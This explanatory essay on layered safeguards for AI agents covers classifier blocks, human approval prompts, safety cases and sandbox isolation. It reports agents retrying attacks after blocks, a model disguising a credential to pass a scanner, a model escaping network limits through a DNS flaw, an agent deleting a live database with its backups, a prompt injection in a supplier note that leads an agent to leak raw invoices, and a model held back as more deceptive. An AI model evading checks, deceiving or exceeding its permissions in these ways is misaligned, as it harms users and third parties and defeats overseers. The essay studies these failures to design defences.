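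These percentages don't directly measure how much harm the classifier would have prevented, because blocking one crucial action may prevent more harm than blocking many minor ones. Anthropic therefore restarted the models after a block in a limited number of replays. Opus 4.7 generally gave up attacking the real target. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again, and Anthropic saw only simple workarounds. The research model rarely continued after a block, but so few of its actions were blocked that it might have done the harm before a block stopped it. If the blocks had been spread evenly through the run, the limit of 20 blocks would have taken effect only after about 290 actions.

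Anthropic doesn't run this classifier in its cybersecurity evaluations, because it would flag too much legitimate activity. A developer could remove the exception to catch more incidents like the third, but this would also block more of the agent's intended work.

### Acceptable steps that add up to harm

A reviewer who judges one action at a time can approve each step towards an outcome that nobody would approve. After its long-running model disguised a credential to get past a scanner, OpenAI concluded that a reviewer also has to consider what the whole sequence of actions would lead to. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether to continue, and so judges a course of action instead of a single command.

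Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give a more ordinary example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the request with how the agent made the file and what the user originally said.

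The researchers tested whether a better prompt helps. They divided 80 volunteers among four prompt designs and asked each person to judge six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
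| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Designs that gave more information clearly had fewer harmful approvals. Stating the combined effect may have reduced them further, but the study was small and the difference between the last two designs is compatible with no effect. Even the best design let through about a quarter of the harmful requests.

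Half of the requests in this study were harmful, so participants had good reason to stay suspicious. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, reviewers using the best design would, at the study's rates, refuse about 1,400 harmless requests in every 10,000 and have a 76% chance of refusing the harmful one. These rates would probably get worse as reviewers came to expect safe requests. The summary also depends on a program that tracks where each file came from. In a separate test, that program detected 89% of violations, and a reviewer would get no useful warning about the rest.

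### Asking about fewer actions

At 33 seconds each, reviewing 300 prompts properly would take a user almost three hours a day, while reviewing ten would take under six minutes. This is a practical reason to ask only about actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data without a backup, sending money or publishing something. If an agent damages a file that has a backup, the user can restore it afterwards.

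Selecting which requests to review also raises the base rate of harmful ones. Suppose a filter reduces the 10,000 requests to 100 and keeps the harmful one. The reviewer from the first example would then reject about 5 harmless requests instead of 500, and would still have a 90% chance of rejecting the harmful one. Sandboxing can do some of this filtering, because an agent needs no permission for actions whose effects stay inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

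The argument for reviewing every action is that a filter can miss a harmful one. If a filter sends 83% of harmful actions to a reviewer who stops 90% of those, together they stop about 75%. The same reviewer would stop 90% by checking every action, if that accuracy lasted. But if people who see everything stop only 13.6% of harmful actions, as in Anthropic's experiment, selective approval does better when the reviewer stops more than about 16% of the harmful actions the filter sends. The choice depends mainly on how well people review long streams of requests, and the available evidence suggests that they do it badly.

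However, people do not necessarily answer more carefully when they get fewer prompts. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately. Another first set standing rules for four categories, such as spending money or deleting something, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of excessive actions that the group blocked was 20 percentage points lower. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, and its members usually said yes when prompted. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

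The result doesn't refute the case for selective approval, because eleven prompts in a simulated day is still a lot and the two designs differed in more than the number of prompts. It does suggest that an operator who already knows an action should never happen should forbid it rather than require approval for it. Approval is more useful for actions that are sometimes right and sometimes disastrous. Developers seem to want it for such actions. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even with auto mode available.

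For such actions, the operator can require approval for every operation of a given type, without relying on a classifier to detect the danger. A cloud provider could hold every request to delete a storage volume until the owner confirms it. A person would then have had to approve the PocketOS deletion, but to judge the request they would have needed to know that the volume held the live database and its backups. A prompt showing only the volume's identification number would not have included that information.

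## Combining training with outside limits

An operator can combine training, restricted permissions and an approval step, hoping that each will prevent harmful actions that the others miss. In a safety case, the operator has to show that the combination is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and many other industries have since adopted them.

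*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make for the safety of an advanced AI system: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls are strong enough to prevent one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Behavioural training mostly supports the argument from trustworthiness.

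### Joining different kinds of evidence

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to answer patients' messages and book appointments. The clinic fears three harmful actions: the agent might delete medical records, send one patient's records to another, or give a routine appointment to someone who needs an ambulance. The chance that a run contains any of these is at most the sum of their separate chances:

P(harm) ≤ P(deletes records) + P(sends records to the wrong patient) + P(books an urgent case as routine)

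Each term needs its own evidence. For deletion, the clinic can show that the agent's credential is read-only, which a technician can check by trying to delete a test record. For disclosure, the harness can block attachment of any records except the logged-in patient's. Neither argument depends on what the model does. No simple rule covers the urgent case, however, because booking appointments is the agent's job. There the clinic has to rely on the model's training and test results. If 30,000 clean test runs support a bound of one in 10,000 for that term, the whole safety case supports a bound of about one in 10,000, however strong the other two arguments are.

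How much the claim depends on training therefore varies by case. The argument about deletion doesn't depend on training at all, as long as the credential is set correctly, but the argument about urgent cases depends on it almost entirely. In terms of the debate-based sketch from the opening section, training is evidence for a low error rate, while outside limits can cap the damage from a single error.

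How much a safety case relies on training also depends on who makes it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, but its definition of developers excludes firms that build products on other companies' models. Those firms often set the agent's permissions. The clinic can count its read-only credential as evidence, but the model's developer can't assume that every customer will be as careful, so the developer's case has to rely more on training.

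Evidence also needs an argument that connects it to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for attaching evidence to a claim without such an argument. In the clinic's case, 30,000 clean runs support the claim only if the test messages resemble real ones and the grader would have detected a bad booking. Those two assumptions are the parts of the argument most likely to be wrong.

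*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports that six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI assessing whether its models could covertly work against their developers, which Apollo calls subversion. They will test four claims: training did not incentivise subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If the claim about detection is false, the claims about tests and internal use lose much of their support, because subversion could have gone unnoticed in both.

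### The arithmetic of layers

The clinic could add two checks on urgent messages. A program could hold any booking if the patient's message contains a phrase from a list, such as "chest pain", and a nurse could read the message behind each routine booking before the agent confirms it. Suppose the model, the program and the nurse each fail on one urgent message in 100. If their failures are independent, all three fail together at a rate of

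0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one urgent message in a million.

Now suppose one urgent message in 1,000 is in a language that the model understands poorly, the phrase list doesn't cover and the nurse can't read. All three layers fail on it. If each layer still fails on one message in 100 overall, it fails on about 0.9% of the remaining messages, and the combined rate is

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

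This is about one in 1,000, a thousand times higher than the result of the first calculation. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference, because each layer's overall failure rate is the same as before. Only the rate at which a layer fails after the earlier ones have failed is higher.

| Layer | Failures among all urgent messages | Failures among messages that got past the earlier layers |
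|---|---|---|
| Model | 1% | 1% |
| Phrase list | 1% | 10.8% |
| Nurse | 1% | 92.6% |

The nurse is as careful as ever, but a message that gets past both the model and the phrase list is probably in the language she can't read.

Making every layer ten times more reliable on the other messages would barely lower the combined failure rate, because nearly all joint failures come from the one shared cause. Adding a nurse who reads the language would lower it far more.

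Layering safeguards doesn't remove the burden of testing either. Under the rule of three, testers would need 3 million urgent messages without a joint failure, as many as for a single safeguard, to show by counting that all three safeguards fail together less than once in a million. They could reduce this number by instructing the model to book 30,000 urgent cases as routine and checking that the phrase list or the nurse catches every one. That would support an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the two checks failing together, and multiplying it by the model's own failure rate of one in 100 gives one in a million. But if the testers write all 30,000 messages in English, the one-in-a-million figure will be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

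### Causes that layers share

The clinic's figure of one in 1,000 is invented, and none of the incident reports gives a real one. But the 2026 incidents show several ways a single cause can defeat more than one layer.

A wrong description of the environment is the clearest example of a fault that can weaken both training and outside limits. In Anthropic's four incidents, the misconfiguration that removed the containment also made the prompt's statement about internet access false, which gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. In the Mythos 5 run, the model's reasoning about a simulation would also have misled a monitor. The filters against cyberattacks were off for a separate reason, and Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The false statement doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour, because Opus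 4.7 had identified its target as real.

An unforeseen situation can defeat several layers because people design the tests, rules and approval prompts around the cases they can imagine. The pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's long-running model missed its new kinds of failure, and the scanner that checked its actions one at a time missed the disguised credential. Some limits are much less vulnerable to this. A firewall that allows only approved addresses also blocks addresses nobody thought of, which a list of forbidden addresses would let through. The clinic's program could likewise hold every message in a language it doesn't recognise. This would delay some harmless bookings, but it would catch the messages that defeated all three layers.

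Layers can also depend on the same component. At PocketOS, one call destroyed both the database and its backups. At OpenAI, a flaw in one shared package store gave many agents a way out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services.

Failures of training and failures of containment tend to occur together in agents, because a model persistent enough to ignore its instructions is also more likely to keep looking until it finds a flaw in the sandbox. Aircraft engineers seldom face this kind of dependence. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's configuration of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI had already spent weeks hardening its research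 environments, and this was at least the third time since May that its agents had got past their network limits. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

### What developers credit training with

Anthropic's 2024 safety case sketches rely very little on training alone. They concern a hypothetical model that might recognise tests and undermine them, so good behaviour in a test is not enough to show that it is safe. In one sketch, the developers look inside the model for features, patterns of activation that correspond to concepts such as deception. They check that these features activate in models deliberately made misaligned. They also steer the model into treating a test as unmonitored use, to see whether its behaviour changes.

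The developers in the sketch never use the features in training, so they can treat them as an independent check on the training. If they did train on the features, the model might learn to suppress them and keep the bad behaviour. Anthropic still concludes that none of its three sketches fully deals with the risk of sabotage, and it expects a real safety case to combine several approaches.

It is hard to keep evidence separate from training. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist objects to developers running the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model, using the results to guide training, and apparently releasing a snapshot once it passes enough of them. Any model released this way will have passed, so passing is weaker evidence that it is aligned.

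Suppose a well-aligned snapshot always passes and a badly aligned one passes 10% of the time. A single snapshot is then ten times as likely to pass if it is well aligned. But if the developer tests up to ten snapshots and releases the first that passes, badly aligned snapshots have a 65% chance of producing at least one pass (1 − 0.9^10, if the results are independent). The developer is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to get a pass with well-aligned snapshots as with badly aligned ones, even without training on the tests.

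In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail, which it presented as a goal for training and not as a measured result. The reasoning is sound, since the other layers had just failed. However, when those layers fail, the same cause has often weakened the model's restraint too. In Anthropic's reconstruction, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm in about a third of runs. If that rate held in real incidents, the training would prevent about two thirds of the harmful runs. That is well worth having, but not nearly enough to justify neglecting the other layers.

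In the same month, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The technical parts of its guidelines are alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI calls alignment training the first line of defence. It involves cleaning up training tasks, avoiding rewards for reward hacking, penalising models that exploit their test environments, and limiting how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. For containment, developers would use snapshots from the training run to attack the sandbox and every service the model could access. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the documentation, and each would have a veto, according to IT之家's *OpenAI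 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

The guidelines cover only training, and OpenAI's account of deployment relies to different degrees on alignment and security measures. In August, the company said that alignment makes harmful actions less likely and that security measures limit what a system can reach. OpenAI relies more on alignment as a model gains access, so it depends more on training in conditions that training did not include, such as live internet access. After training, employees use the model before its public release, which provides some of the missing evidence about its behaviour in those conditions, and a safety review precedes each move to the next stage.

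Evidence about alignment can also count against a model. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Failing such tests is a much stronger reason to withhold a model than passing them is to release it. thezvi calls OpenAI's guidelines a good aspirational list, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

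OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They want developers to show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold.

Feakins and colleagues object that in most safety cases for frontier AI, developers argue that a finished system is safe to release because they could not find anything wrong with it. The safety case for an aircraft engine rests partly on test flights without a crash, but also on decisions engineers made throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to identify hazards early, change the training in response, and keep revising the safety case until they retire the system. Otherwise the safety case may become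 what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision.

OpenAI's guidelines partly address this objection, because they apply before release and include reviews of the training data. But they cover only one phase of training. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case" because decisions in different phases affect one another.

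Their own approach also faces a difficulty that engine design does not. An engineer who thickens a fan blade can calculate roughly how it will respond when a bird hits it, but a developer who adds examples of ethical advice to the training data has no similar way to calculate the effect on database deletions. Even Kutasov and colleagues, whose advice examples worked well, could not fully explain several of their results. Careful decisions during development are a good reason for more confidence, but developers still need tests to estimate a failure rate, and those tests have limits.

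### Substitute or complement

The case for relying on outside limits instead of training is strongest when an agent can do its job without the dangerous permission. A model in training, for example, does not need access to strangers' servers. thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, who argues that a laboratory should run reinforcement learning only if it can guarantee that the run won't interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure, and that any difficulty in giving that guarantee is the laboratory's problem. Anthropic's view that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents supports his argument.

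Outside limits are also easier to check than training. Engineers can inspect a network rule or physically disconnect a machine, but nobody can yet inspect a model and confirm that it will never attack a stranger. From this point of view, OpenAI's September escape is a reason to build better isolation, not to trust the model more. If an agent only reads invoices and adds up totals, its operator could withhold every other permission and would then need training only for accuracy.

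This argument fails when the agent needs a permission that can also cause harm. If a rule can't distinguish a deletion of user 7731 that the administrator wanted from one the administrator didn't want, it must allow both or block both. Blocking both would stop the agent from doing its job. If the rule allows both, the number of wrong deletions depends on how often the model proposes them, so preventing them again depends on training. An approval step passes the decision to a person, who may also approve the wrong deletion.

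Outside limits can reduce the damage from an agent's mistakes, although they don't change its error rate. Suppose an agent deletes 1,000 accounts a day and chooses the wrong one once in 10,000 times, or about once every ten days. A two-day undo period lets the operator reverse any mistake someone notices within that time, and a cap of 100 deletions an hour stops a malfunctioning agent from deleting every customer's account overnight.

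Training also reduces how often agents test the outside limits. Suppose a sandbox has a flaw that an agent finds in one out of every 10,000 runs in which it looks for a way out. A model that looks for a way out in 1% of its runs will escape about ten times in 10 million runs. If training reduces the search rate to one run in 10,000, the expected number of escapes falls to 0.1 with the same sandbox. Conversely, training that accidentally rewards a model for getting round obstacles makes every barrier less reliable.

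Developers usually respond to an incident by blocking the route the model took or training away the behaviour that led to it. In July, thezvi warned in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem in this way is "sitting on a time bomb". Patching the sandbox leaves the model just as inclined to look for other gaps, which retraining alone does not close.

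The two kinds of safeguard may also become harder to keep separate. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If a model writes the sandbox's rules and maintains its network settings, confidence in the sandbox will partly depend on how well the developer trained that model. Engineers could reduce this dependence by having a simple, trusted program check a proof that the code is correct, though the model would still choose the rules.
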